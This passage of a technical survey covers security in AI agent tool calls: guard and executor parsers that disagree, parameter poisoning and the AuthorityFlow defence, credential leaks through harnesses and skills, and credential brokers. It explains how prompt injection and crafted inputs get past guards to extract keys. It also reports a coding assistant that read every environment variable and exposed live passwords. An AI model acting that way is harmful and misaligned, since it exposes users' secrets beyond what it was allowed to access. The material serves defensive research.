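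Models routinely leave out optional fields. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz had six commercial models call a test tool with an optional field that had a default, and five omitted the field in all 40 of their calls. The test covered only a few small tools, so the rate may differ elsewhere, but a guard has to handle omissions in ordinary use.

### Several parsers for one call

Before any check, a program must parse the call, converting its text into data. This usually happens several times, since the provider, a gateway, the software kit, the framework, the guard and the executor may each parse the same text, often with different libraries. JSON leaves some choices to the parser. For instance, Dusseault and colleagues state that the behaviour is undefined if an object contains the same key twice. Libraries also differ in how they handle very large numbers.

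Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave identical texts to twelve parser set-ups and compared the results. Ordinary calls caused no disagreement. When the texts contained irregular field names, 43 of the 55 pairs of deployed parsers disagreed at least once about the value of the field under test.

They also compared how two official MCP kits handle unusual values. Of the 22 inputs that at least one kit accepted, the other rejected 21. This count overstates how much the kits differ, because only two design choices account for all 21 rejections. Twenty of those inputs were very large whole numbers, and one was a number written as text. A rejection is also fairly safe, because the call does not run.

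The risk is greater when both components accept the text but parse it as different calls, because the executor can then run a call the guard did not approve. Replacing the guard with a person does not remove the problem, because the approval prompt shows only one component's interpretation.

Correcting parsers one at a time doesn't help much either. Each parser may behave as documented, and the disagreement appears only when an operator combines two of them. When the maintainers of MCP's Go SDK replaced its parser to remove one disagreement, the new parser introduced another, which its developers had to remove in a later version.

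### What each defence guarantees

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared several defences and assumed an attacker who knows which one is in place. The defences guarantee different things:

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strict validation | The call, as the guard parses it, fits the schema | The executor may parse the text differently |
| Provider strict mode | The model's output fits the schema when it leaves the provider | Later changes to the text, and schemas that a hostile server wrote |
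| Comparing two parsers | Those two parsers agree on the call | The executor may use another parser |
| Shared parse | The guard and the executor act on the same fields and values | Whether the values are the right ones |

In the main comparison, strict validation stopped none of the nine test inputs. All nine were valid under the schema, and the executor still parsed the original text itself. Comparing two parsers did better, but one pair missed three inputs and another missed one. A design in which the guard parses the call and forwards the original text also stopped nothing, because the executor parsed that text again.

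Provider strict mode works earlier, while the model is writing. Sharma and Mehta describe the underlying technique, constrained decoding. A model normally selects each token from its whole vocabulary, but here the provider's software first removes the tokens that could not lead to a valid result. After `"days":`, for example, the model could write a digit but not a letter. In the tests by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, OpenAI's strict mode always produced complete calls, so the disagreement over omitted fields disappeared. Strict mode is therefore a good remedy for gaps like the one in the customer tool, but it doesn't control what a gateway does to the text afterwards.

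The shared parse removes the second reading:

1. The harness parses the original text once. If the approved schema marks an argument as containing further JSON, the harness parses that too.
2. It keeps only the fields that the approved schema declares, at every level, and fills in the declared defaults.
3. The guard checks the resulting object.
4. The executor runs that same object. If it is a separate program, the guard sends the object in canonical form, a fixed way of writing JSON in which each field appears once and each number has only one spelling.
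5. The guard attaches a cryptographic seal that covers the call and its identifier. The executor verifies the seal before it parses anything and runs the call only under that identifier.

With the customer tool, the harness adds a limit of 1,000 to the call, the guard refuses the completed call, and the executor never receives the original call, which had no limit. Tying approval to a fingerprint of the original text would not provide this protection, because the guard and the executor could still interpret that text differently.

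None of the nine inputs got past the shared parse. In a larger test, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tried 7,412 crafted inputs, and again none got through, though most would have failed without any defence. With one pairing of guard and executor, 361 of them led to a forbidden action with no defence, and 352 still did under strict validation. The drop from 361 to zero is therefore a better measure of the defence than the total of 7,412. The shared parse also blocked none of 1,120 harmless calls, 200 of which had left out a default.

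Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz state several limits. The shared parse does not check types, so a harness still needs a separate validator. It does not follow `oneOf` or `anyOf`, which schemas use to offer alternatives. It looks inside a string of JSON text only if the approved schema marks the string as such, and no schema in the survey did. For 24 of the tools, a note in the description was the only sign that an argument held JSON text. The seal does not protect against someone who has the key. An exact copy of a sealed call can also run again within a certain time unless the executor records the calls it has run.

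Another practical obstacle is that the owner of a remote server must cooperate, because the executor has to verify the seal and accept the canonical form. A user can install a better guard on her own machine but cannot change how someone else's server parses what it receives. If the server has made a new field required since the user approved its schema, it will reject the stripped call. That failure is at least visible and prompts someone to look at the new schema.

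### A valid value from the wrong source

A call can contain the wrong value even when every component reads it the same way. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay her rent. The bank's payee record contains her landlord's account number, but an earlier transfer has a note with a different number and a claim that the landlord has changed banks. If the model uses the number from the note, it calls the right tool with the right amount and a well-formed account number. As with the redirected email, neither a validator nor a guard that looks for unexpected actions would detect the error.

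*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) calls this parameter poisoning. Unlike in tool poisoning, the attacker doesn't need to control a tool or its schema. A guard cannot ban all argument values that come from outside text, because many tasks depend on them. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, the account number should come from the email.

The AuthorityFlow defence checks whether the source of a value was entitled to set it for this request. It runs between the model and the executor and uses a second language model as a verifier.

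1. It divides each tool result into pieces with the same origin, such as a field that the bank maintains or a note that anyone can write. It rates each piece as high, low or unknown in authority. From the user's request, it works out which pieces may determine which facts, and it fixes these permissions before it examines the call.
2. For each argument, it traces the facts on which the value depends and the text that supplied them.
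3. It accepts a fact only if the text supports it and every source of that text has permission to determine it.

In symbols, V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ A(E, f), where E is the evidence for the fact f. S is 1 if the evidence supports the fact, and A is 1 if the sources of that evidence have permission to determine it. The call runs only if V is 1 for every fact behind every important argument. In the rent example, the note supports the new account number (S = 1) but has no permission to determine where the rent goes (A = 0), so AuthorityFlow blocks the payment.

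AuthorityFlow's benchmark has 144 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Agents attempted each task twice, once with clean content and once with an attacker's text present. An attack succeeded if the attacker's value appeared in a tool call that ran. AuthorityFlow reduced the attack success rate from 93% to 9% for agents using Qwen3.6-27B, and from 58% to 6% for those using GPT-4o.

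The benchmark also covered defences designed for other forms of prompt injection. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. DRIFT checks calls against constraints that it sets in advance, and CaMeL restricts which data may flow into which call. The results for Qwen3.6-27B were:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
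|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Spotlighting | 69.4% | 92.4% | 25.7% |
| DRIFT | 39.6% | 86.1% | 44.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.7% | 43.8% | 29.2% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% | 27.1% |
| AuthorityFlow with correction | 9.0% | 84.7% | 58.3% |

CaMeL stopped more attacks than AuthorityFlow, but its agents completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks. AuthorityFlow reduced task completion far less. By itself, it mostly blocks the wrong payment without making the correct one, so an attacker can still prevent the task from being done. The last row adds a step that proposes a new value for the blocked argument, and the new value must pass the same check. With this step, the agents completed more than half of the attacked tasks.

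Wang, Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the check on sources, 62.5% of attacks succeeded, so checking only whether some text supports a value is a weak defence. Without permissions tailored to the request, the attack success rate hardly changed, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 59.7%, evidently because a fixed list of trusted sources blocks too much legitimate work.

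The 9% figure represents 13 successful attacks in 144 cases, on a benchmark that the researchers designed along with the defence. The result also depends on the verifier. With Llama-3.3-70B as the verifier, 24.3% of attacks succeeded and the agents completed only 62.5% of the harmless tasks. Since the verifier is a language model that reads the attacker's text, an attacker can try to mislead it too. Wang, Ma and colleagues list its resistance to more elaborate deception as future work. They also warn that ambiguous requests and incomplete information about tools make the permissions uncertain.

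### What a schema cannot express

A schema can require an account number to have a certain length, but it has no keyword for "the account of the person the user named" or "a record that this user may open". The notation's designers left such conditions out on purpose. Under the draft by Dusseault and colleagues, a validator's result may depend only on the schema and the data being checked, and any check against outside sources is beyond the standard's scope. The service's database records ownership. The user's intention is, at best, expressed in ordinary language in her request, and AuthorityFlow relies on a fallible model to extract it.

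Getting parsers to agree also has no general solution yet, though it looks like the easier problem. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend that MCP require every set of arguments to have a single valid reading and that schemas mark the arguments that contain JSON text. The August 2026 draft of JSON Schema still leaves repeated keys undefined, and its editors say it is not ready for implementors to adopt. Operators therefore have to test how their own guard and executor parse a call, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

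## How credentials leak inside a harness

An agent can make the call its user wanted and still expose the credential used for it. In the weather example, the executor attaches the API key to the request, and the model never sees the key. But many harnesses leave keys in files and variables that the agent can read, then copy much of what the agent reads into logs and later prompts.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe such a leak as a chain of five stages. They work for Corvic AI, which makes a credential broker, but the chain doesn't depend on their product:

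1. **Introduction:** someone puts a reusable secret where the agent can read it, for example in a message, a source file or an MCP server's configuration.
2. **Propagation:** the harness and the model copy the secret to other places.
3. **Trigger:** a prompt injection, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error leads the agent to disclose or misuse the secret.
4. **Execution:** the secret authorises an action, such as reading, changing or deleting data.
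5. **Persistence:** the secret keeps working outside the agent and the session in which it leaked.

A leak can skip a stage. For example, if a developer publishes a file that contains a key, a stranger can use the key without involving the agent.

### The path of one key

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to write a script that fetches the weather forecast. Her API key is in `.env`, a file in which many projects keep their settings. The agent reads the file and runs a first version of the script, which fails with an error message that repeats the whole request, including the key. The agent corrects the script, saves the working command to its memory and hands the remaining work to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts for part of the task. The developer gets a working script, and by then her key may be in most of these places:

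| Place | How the key gets there | How it spreads further |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user pastes it into a message | The harness sends the message again in every later round |
| Configuration file | The user follows a setup guide | Someone publishes the project folder |
| Environment | The harness loads settings into variables | Programs that the harness starts usually inherit them |
| Command output | A script prints its settings | The harness returns the output to the model |
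| Error message | A failed request repeats its address or headers | The harness returns the error to the model |
| Model context | The harness adds files, output and errors | Each round sends the context to the model's provider |
| Session log | The harness records the conversation | Someone shares the log or backs it up |
| Memory | The model saves a command that worked | The harness loads it into later tasks |
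| Generated code | The model writes the key into the script | The developer publishes the script |
| Sub-agent | The first agent includes the key in its instructions | The second agent has its own context, log and memory |

Kenney and colleagues argue that a design can eliminate the introduction and propagation stages by keeping reusable credentials out of both the model's context and the agent's running code. Credential brokers attempt this. Without a broker, each row needs its own protection.

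### How keys get in

Some keys enter a harness through the files that connect an agent to its tools. GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them were valid. It also mentions quickstart guides that tell developers to paste credentials. The vendor's count covers only public files, so it doesn't show what share of MCP servers handle credentials badly.

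Developers also put keys in instruction files, which describe how a coding agent should work on a project. Radware's *The New .env* found that in two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a key this way, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. Radware concludes that developers paste live keys into instruction files to make the agent work, even when they keep keys out of the rest of the documentation.

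This can happen even when the original key is stored in a secrets manager, a program that keeps credentials in protected storage and releases them on request. GitGuardian (2025) examined 2,584 repositories that used one and found leaked secrets in 5.1%, compared with 4.6% across GitHub. Developers evidently copy secrets out of secrets managers and into code, though the small difference doesn't show that using one makes leaks more likely.

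### From printed output to model context

The most detailed evidence on propagation concerns agent skills. A skill is a downloadable package that combines written instructions for the model with scripts for it to run. Many harnesses run these scripts directly on the user's machine, where they can read its variables and configuration files. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a public marketplace, in February 2026. They randomly sampled 17,022 of its 170,226 skills and narrowed them down in three steps:

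1. **Static analysis.** A keyword search found possible credentials in the prose or code of 8,679 skills. The researchers then looked for sentences about handling credentials and for code that sent, printed or saved them. This left 3,156 skills.
2. **Sandbox tests.** They ran each of these skills with Claude Code in an isolated container, using fake credentials with a marker unique to that skill. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary request and three times with hostile instructions in the content it processed. The tests flagged 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run.
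3. **Manual review.** Three researchers compared each flagged skill's behaviour with its documentation. They cleared 907 skills that had sent credentials only where they had said they would and needed to.

The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 security issues. The researchers judged 83 skills malicious, with 337 issues between them. The other 437 leaked through carelessness and accounted for 1,371 issues:

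| Careless practice | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Printing or logging credentials | 1,007 | 352 |
| Writing credentials into code, documentation or configuration | 249 | 107 |
| Passing credentials in command-line arguments or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Leaving credentials in temporary files, command histories or caches | 5 | 5 |

Printing made up 73.5% of the careless issues. Programmers often print a value to check that a login works, which does little harm on their own screen, but a harness captures what a script prints because the model needs the result. One skill for Google's office software printed the access token and the refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens. The harness put both into the model's context, and the researchers confirmed in the sandbox that a prompt injection could extract them.

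Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) leaked credentials while running normally, but their sandbox results support a lower number. For 237 skills, the leak appeared under hostile instructions and in at most one of the three ordinary runs. The other 283 leaked in at least two ordinary runs, and 200 of those were carelessly written rather than malicious, so many skills can leak credentials without an attacker.

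The count of affected skills may be too low. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and it missed credentials that the code stored in a variable before sending. All the skills came from one marketplace, so the rate elsewhere could be higher or lower. The researchers also found signs of AI assistance in 72% of the cases with hardcoded credentials. Without the same percentage for skills that did not leak, this doesn't show that AI assistance made the mistake more likely.

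### Why reviewers needed both prose and code

In 397 of the 520 skills (76.3%), the researchers needed both the instructions and the code to identify the leak. The code alone was enough for 107 skills, and the instructions alone for 16.

This follows partly from the study's definition of a leak as exposure to a recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs. Code may show that a key goes to a certain address, but whether the user should expect that depends on the description. One malicious skill advertised weather forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker. Similar code might be legitimate in a backup tool. In other cases, neither the prose nor the code looks suspicious by itself, but the prose instructs the model to pass the user's credential to a function that forwards it to an undeclared address.

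Scanning code is still useful. It flagged 2,958 of the 3,156 skills sent to the sandbox. But a person had to read the descriptions to decide which skills were leaking, and that kind of review is hard to automate for a marketplace of 170,000 skills.

### A permission rule that stored passwords

The harness itself can also write a secret to disk. Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands, and if the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule to a settings file in the project folder. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reported in November 2026 that some of these rules contain the exact command, including any password in it. Apiiro, the security company that investigated, reproduced the problem with two current models and attributed it to Claude Code rather than to either model.

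To keep the file private, Claude Code tells git, the program that tracks and shares code, to ignore it, but stores that instruction in the developer's personal settings on one computer. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that the protection isn't copied with the project. If a colleague copies the project to another machine, git may track and share the file there.

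Three companies have measured the result in different places:

| Company | What it searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera | About 46,500 packages in npm, a public library of JavaScript code | 428 packages with the settings file, and live credentials in 33 of the files |
| Apiiro | 104,185 copies of the file on public GitHub in November 2026 | 1,379 different secrets in 1,122 files |
| GitGuardian | Uploads to public GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 different credentials, of which 5,343 worked when detected |

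The Lakera figures come from TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), and GitGuardian's come from Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). Apiiro looked at files that were still publicly available and did not test the credentials, though one organisation it warned confirmed that its key worked. GitGuardian also included files that developers had since deleted, which helps explain its much larger total.

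Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said that the exposed files must have been created and uploaded by hand, because the program excludes the file when creating it. According to Infobae, GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. This is strong evidence that the secrets got into the file through the permission prompt, but it doesn't show who uploaded them. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit (a saved set of changes) that named Claude as co-author had changed the file, so the agent seems to have taken part in many of the uploads.

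Leaks of this kind fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why. Apiiro also found secrets in other files, including chat transcripts, agent memory files and handoff notes, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*.

### Disclosure without an attacker

*'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reports a case that began with a routine code review. A coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it collected all the variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. The assistant admitted to leaking production passwords and tokens for a personnel system after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions. A model's admission is weak evidence, since it can write a plausible account of events that did not happen. The report includes no independent check,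 so the details remain unverified.

A small experiment shows the underlying behaviour is easy to reproduce. Kevin Roleke, who sells a product that filters traffic to models, placed realistic fake secrets in six software projects and recorded everything that Claude Code and Codex, another coding agent, sent to their model providers. When he asked them to look around the code and help with setup, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. The request invited the agents to read configuration files, so other tasks may expose less. "Leak" here means the secret reached the company that runs the model. Whether this leads to harm depends on what that company stores and who can read it.

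The agents needed to know which settings existed, but probably not their values. A harness could offer a tool that lists the setting names in a configuration file and withholds their values. This would not protect the values if the agent can open the file another way, as coding agents with command-line access usually can.

A secret in the context can also end up in the agent's work. Endor Labs, a software security company, warns that an assistant may copy a live token from `.env` into new code. Even if the developer has told git to ignore `.env`, that rule doesn't cover the file that now contains the token.

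### What a leaked key can do and how long it lasts

The damage at the execution stage depends on what the credential permits. Someone who steals a key to a weather service might only run up a bill, but more than a third of the secrets that Apiiro found gave direct access to a database. According to iTnews, they included the owner password for a medical-records app's database and 43 logins to public servers, some with full administrative rights.

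GitGuardian reported that 70% of the secrets leaked in 2022 still worked in 2025. Secrets can also remain in a project after someone deletes them from the current version, because Git keeps earlier versions. GitLab notes that hundreds of the secrets in the Claude Code case existed only in those earlier versions.

Forks, which are independent copies of a repository, make secrets even harder to delete, because removing a secret from the original doesn't remove it from the forks. After developers deleted credentials from 107 repositories in response to the skills study, Chen, Zhang and colleagues still found the same credentials in more than 50 forks. Packaged software has a similar problem. GitGuardian found one token in 559 versions of a single package on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software.

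Published secrets may enter the training data of other models. The Hacker News' *12,000+ API Keys and Passwords Found in Public Datasets* (2025) reported that Truffle Security had found nearly 12,000 working secrets in one archive of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages used to train language models. This doesn't show that any model can output the secrets, but their owners cannot remove them from copies of the archive that others have already downloaded.

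### Scanning for secrets

One of the two main tests that secret scanners use is a pattern test, which searches for a known format. Amazon's access keys begin with `AKIA`, and many GitHub tokens begin with `ghp_`. A pattern test is fast and produces few false positives, but it only works if the format is known in advance.

An entropy test looks for strings that seem random. It commonly uses Shannon's formula, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. A string of one repeated character scores 0, and a string of sixteen different characters scores 4. Long random keys therefore tend to score high.

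Scanners that detect secrets by their randomness often miss passwords that people choose. The password `lisbon2026` has a Shannon entropy of about 3.12 bits per character, while the tool name `get_forecast` has about 3.25. A threshold low enough to catch this password would also flag the tool name and a lot of other code. Scanners can reduce false alarms by looking for nearby words such as "password", but a command may not contain any. Cybernews quotes Apiiro's explanation that a password typed into a command is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line".

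Of the 1,122 Claude Code files with a secret, the scanner gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Neither scanner flagged 215 of them, or 19%. The true share missed may be higher, because the total includes only files in which Apiiro had found a secret. Credentials of this kind, passwords and tokens without a standard format, made up more than half of all the leaks that GitGuardian detected in 2024.

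Encoding defeats pattern tests even for keys in well-known formats. Base64, which writes data as plain letters and digits, turns a key that begins with `AKIA` into text that begins with `QUtJ`. A scanner can search for the encoded prefix too, but Base64 converts three characters at a time, so the prefix's encoded form depends on how many characters come before it. A scanner can decode the text first, but this requires guessing which encoding someone used and how many times. One skill in the study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues contained a client secret in Base64, which anyone who installed the skill could decode.

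### Redacting what the scanner finds

Redaction replaces a detected secret with a placeholder. To keep the secret from the model, the harness has to redact a script's output before adding it to the context, because redacting only the log leaves the original in the context. Chen, Zhang and colleagues recommend the earlier redaction for printed output, and Knostic, a security company, has built a layer that scans every tool result before storage.

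The secret remains in the model's context because the harness resends the conversation in every round. Long after the log has been cleaned, the model can still write the secret into a command, a file or a sub-agent's instructions. The harness could remove it from the context too, but the provider would already have received it in earlier requests, and any copies the model had written elsewhere would remain.

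Kenney and colleagues recommend removing login headers, cookies, secrets in URLs and signed links from logs. These are good targets because the harness can find them by their position in a request, regardless of their values. The same secret in a sentence or an error message has no fixed position, and they acknowledge that pattern-based detection can miss unknown formats.

A harness that loaded the secrets itself can also search all output for those exact values. This catches `lisbon2026` without any entropy test. It misses secrets that the harness did not load, such as a password the agent finds in an old file. It also misses values that a script has encoded or split across two lines. Very short passwords match harmless text, and if the harness blanks out part of a file name or an identifier by mistake, the agent may fail at its task, which gives operators a reason to loosen the filter.

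### Copies that nobody can list

The most reliable response to a leak is to rotate the credential, which means the service cancels the old one and issues a replacement. Every copy of the old credential then stops working, including those nobody has found. But the owner must first know that it leaked, and the scanners' failures show how easily a leak goes unnoticed. Rotation also cannot undo anything someone has already done with the old credential.

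Some secrets are harder to replace. Changing an encryption key does not protect old files that a thief has already copied along with the old key. The recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet cannot be changed, so the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before a thief takes it. Who received a copy of these secrets, and when, matters a great deal.

Harnesses keep no complete record of where a secret goes. A log may show that the agent opened `.env`, but not whether a later command contained a value from it, because the model's output isn't labeled with its source. The harness, the model's provider, git and any tool that received the text also keep separate records, if they keep any. Searching those records for the secret can miss encoded copies, and it requires giving the secret to more programs. An owner can confirm that an old key no longer works, but nobody can be sure that every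 copy is gone or that no one else used the key while it was valid.

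## Keeping credentials out of the model's reach

A credential broker keeps a service's key outside the agent's sandbox and adds it to each request just before the request goes to that service. An agent using a broker can fetch a weather forecast but can't read the weather service's key, print it or send it to a stranger.

### One request through a broker

To put the weather service behind a broker, an operator first registers it. The broker stores the key together with a record of where and how to use it:

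```json
{
  "connection": "weather",
  "host": "api.weather.example",
  "header": "X-API-Key",
  "allowed_requests": ["GET /forecast"],
  "allowed_callers": ["travel-assistant"]
}
```

The model needs only the name of the connection. To get a forecast, it writes a call like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_request",
  "arguments": {
    "connection": "weather",
    "method": "GET",
    "path": "/forecast?city=Lisbon&days=7"
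  }
}
```

The broker then handles the request:

1. It identifies the agent or session that sent the request and checks that this caller may use the connection.
2. It takes the host from its own record and checks that the record allows this method and path.
3. It adds the key in the recorded header. This happens outside the sandbox, so code that the model wrote cannot read the finished request.
4. It sends the request to the recorded host over an encrypted connection.
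5. It removes any copy of the key from the reply and returns the rest to the harness.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the company previously ran model-generated code in the same container as credentials. To steal the tokens, an attacker would have needed only a prompt injection that got the model to read its own environment, and could then have used them to start new, unrestricted sessions. In the newer design, a proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the outside service, so neither the model nor the harness handles the credential.

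*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a group of healthcare agents whose keys had been scattered across shell settings, configuration files and `.env` files. Each agent now has a sidecar, a helper program that runs in a separate container and holds all the agent's keys. The sidecar also limits the rate, destination and size of the agent's requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the sidecar but cannot steal the keys.

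The second step matters because a prompt injection can change anything the model writes. joe-b-security's *Improving a Coding Agent Harness* presents a small broker in which the model does name a destination. The broker compares it with the domain stored for that key and then connects to the stored domain, so a bug in the comparison would not send the key to the wrong host.

The developer tested this broker in four trials with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. An authenticated request worked, and the harness refused a request to an unlisted host. When the model tried to bypass the broker from the command line, the operating system blocked the connection. In the fourth trial, the developer asked the model to print the file that held the secrets. The command read the key, but a filter replaced it before the output entered the session history. The filter matched only the key's exact value, so it would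 have missed an encoded copy. The developer describes the file as a stand-in for a proper secrets manager. A real broker has to keep its keys somewhere the agent's code cannot open.

### Placeholders at the network edge

Many programs read their key from an environment variable, where a hijacked agent can read it too. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* warns of this risk with Hermes, Nous's own agent. A broker with named connections avoids the problem, but existing programs aren't written to call one.

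Placeholders let those programs run unchanged. The environment variable contains a harmless placeholder, which the program puts into a request as if it were the key. All traffic leaves through a proxy outside the sandbox, which replaces the placeholder with the real key if the request is going to the right domain. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each request, swap the key in and re-encrypt it. The sandbox must therefore trust certificates that the proxy issues, and the operator must also protect the private key that signs them.

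Products differ in where they allow the swap. In the standard set-up that Docker's *Manage credentials* describes, the proxy writes the key into one configured header. Docker's *Credentials* describes an option that replaces the placeholder anywhere in traffic to the chosen domain, for services that expect the key in the body of a request. This option is riskier because the same host may accept both logins and public comments, as on a code-hosting site. If the agent wrote the placeholder into a comment, the proxy would insert the real key and the site would publish it.

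A service's reply can also expose a credential to the model. An example in OpenAI's *Shell*, a guide to running commands in hosted containers, sends a key to a service that returns the headers it received, then asks the model to report what it sees. If the reply were unfiltered, the model would see the key. OpenAI states that raw values do not appear in the model's context, so in this example the key must be filtered out of the reply before it reaches the model.

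Exceptions and defaults can weaken the protection. Docker swaps in the real key only for encrypted requests and forwards plain HTTP requests without it, which is the safer choice. But it doesn't strip credentials that the program supplies itself, so a key the agent found in an old file still goes out. Docker also has a setting that passes real login tokens into the sandbox. Deno's sandbox ties placeholders to named hosts but allows outbound connections to any host unless the developer sets a list of permitted ones. The key stays safe under that default, but a hijacked agent could send the user's files anywhere. OpenAI blocks network access by default and warns developers not to permit domains that an attacker could use to receive stolen data.

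### Short-lived and narrow tokens

Another approach gives the agent a real token but makes it less useful to a thief. The token's scope limits what it can do, such as reading a calendar but not changing it. Its audience identifies the service that should accept it, so a calendar token shouldn't work for the mailbox. The token expires, often within minutes or hours. Some tokens work only for the program that received them, which must prove its identity with each use.

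This helps when one agent delegates work to another. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) presents a broker of about 160 lines of Python that issues such tokens. A person's login determines the first token. When an agent starts a sub-agent, it exchanges its token for a new one whose permissions must be a subset of its own. For example, a mail agent can let a sub-agent read messages but not send them. The sub-agent can add restrictions but cannot remove any, because removing one would invalidate the broker's signature.

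The broker checks every tool call without using a model. In the tests, it blocked four attacks that succeeded in an ordinary set-up: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra privileges and a compromised sub-agent. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but not how it would perform in a real deployment. A hijacked agent can still do whatever its own token allows.

Anthropic considered narrowly scoped tokens and judged them insufficient by themselves, because a developer who chooses a narrow scope assumes that the model can't do much harm with it, and more capable models may prove that assumption wrong. That is a reason to keep tokens out of the sandbox, but narrowing them is still useful, since a broker can hold a narrow token as easily as a broad one, and the narrow token limits the damage if the broker fails.

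The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What the agent's code can read | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The real key | Copy the key to any reachable address, where it works until the owner cancels it |
| Placeholder | A stand-in | Send any request to the permitted domain |
| Short-lived, narrow token | A real token | Use the token within its scope until it expires |
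| Broker with named connections | The name of a connection | Make any request that the broker's rules allow |

One product can also combine these designs. For code repositories, Anthropic uses the access token while setting up the sandbox and configures git to use it, so the agent can push changes without handling the token. This protects the token only if the agent can't read it from where git stores it. Git ordinarily keeps a token included in the repository's remote address in a plain-text configuration file.

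### The Corvic experiments

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their own company. They ran 16 probes as code inside its sandbox, with the expected result of each fixed in advance. Five probes tested whether a credential was bound to its host. Ten covered environment variables, the file system, disclosure to other sites, visibility to the calling code and cloud metadata services, with two probes for each. The last checked that an authorised request worked. All 16 had the expected security outcome.

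The most informative result was that a request to GitHub returned the identity of a logged-in user, although the code had supplied no login header and contained no key. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables matched a known credential format, and none of the 12 usual credential files that the researchers looked for existed. Three services that send back whatever they receive returned no credential. OpenAI's API rejected requests as unauthenticated, so the vault had not attached the GitHub credential there. Two internal addresses from which programs on cloud servers can often obtain credentials did not respond within six seconds, but Kenney and colleagues point out that a timeout shows only that the address was unreachable during that run.

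A second connection, to the economic data service FRED, failed. FRED expects its key in the query part of the web address, but the vault's record put it in a header, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Nothing leaked, and Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure does not reduce the 16 out of 16. The failure does make the FRED results less informative than the GitHub ones, since a broker that never attached a key would pass the same secrecy tests. A developer whose connection keeps failing may also be tempted to paste the key into the agent's configuration.

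The experiments left out several situations that could defeat a broker:

- **Redirects:** an approved service can reply that the client should ask a different address. If the broker follows and keeps the login header, the key goes to the new address.
- **DNS rebinding:** an attacker changes which machine a domain name points to between the broker's check and its connection.
- **Token refresh:** when a token expires, the service issues a new one in a reply. If that reply reaches the agent, so does the token.
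- **A compromised destination:** an approved service receives the key by design, so an attacker who controls it has the key.

Kenney and colleagues also did not test browser tools, MCP session state, or properties such as encryption at rest and separation between customers. They describe the study as a small functional check, not a certification. Independent testers would need to cover the untested cases before operators could rely on the result.

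The researchers also rated eight threats by likelihood and impact, with and without the vault, on a combined scale of up to 25. With the vault, the score for finding a credential in the running environment fell from 20 to 4, but the score for a connection with excessive privileges fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements rather than measurements, but the smaller drop is plausible because moving a key into a vault does not change what the key can do.

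### From credentials to sensitive data

An agent can also leak an invoice, a medical form or a customer's address once the model has read it. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, extend the broker's separation from keys to data of this kind. In their example, an agent reads an invoice and sends it to the person who must approve it:

1. **Read:** a trusted gateway stores the invoice and gives the agent a reference ID, such as `INV_42`, with a short summary of the vendor, amount and due date.
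2. **Plan:** the model works from the summary. It can pass the ID to another agent or save it in memory, but neither can turn the ID back into the invoice.
3. **Preview:** the agent proposes to send `INV_42` to the approver. The gateway adds the identity of the caller and the session, and a policy engine approves or denies that exact request.
4. **Commit:** a trusted executor checks the approval, retrieves the invoice and sends it. No other component can reach the mail service.

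The reference ID is an unpredictable pointer to the credential, not an encrypted copy of it, so it contains nothing to decode. It works only for a particular caller and session, during a set period, and with certain destinations.

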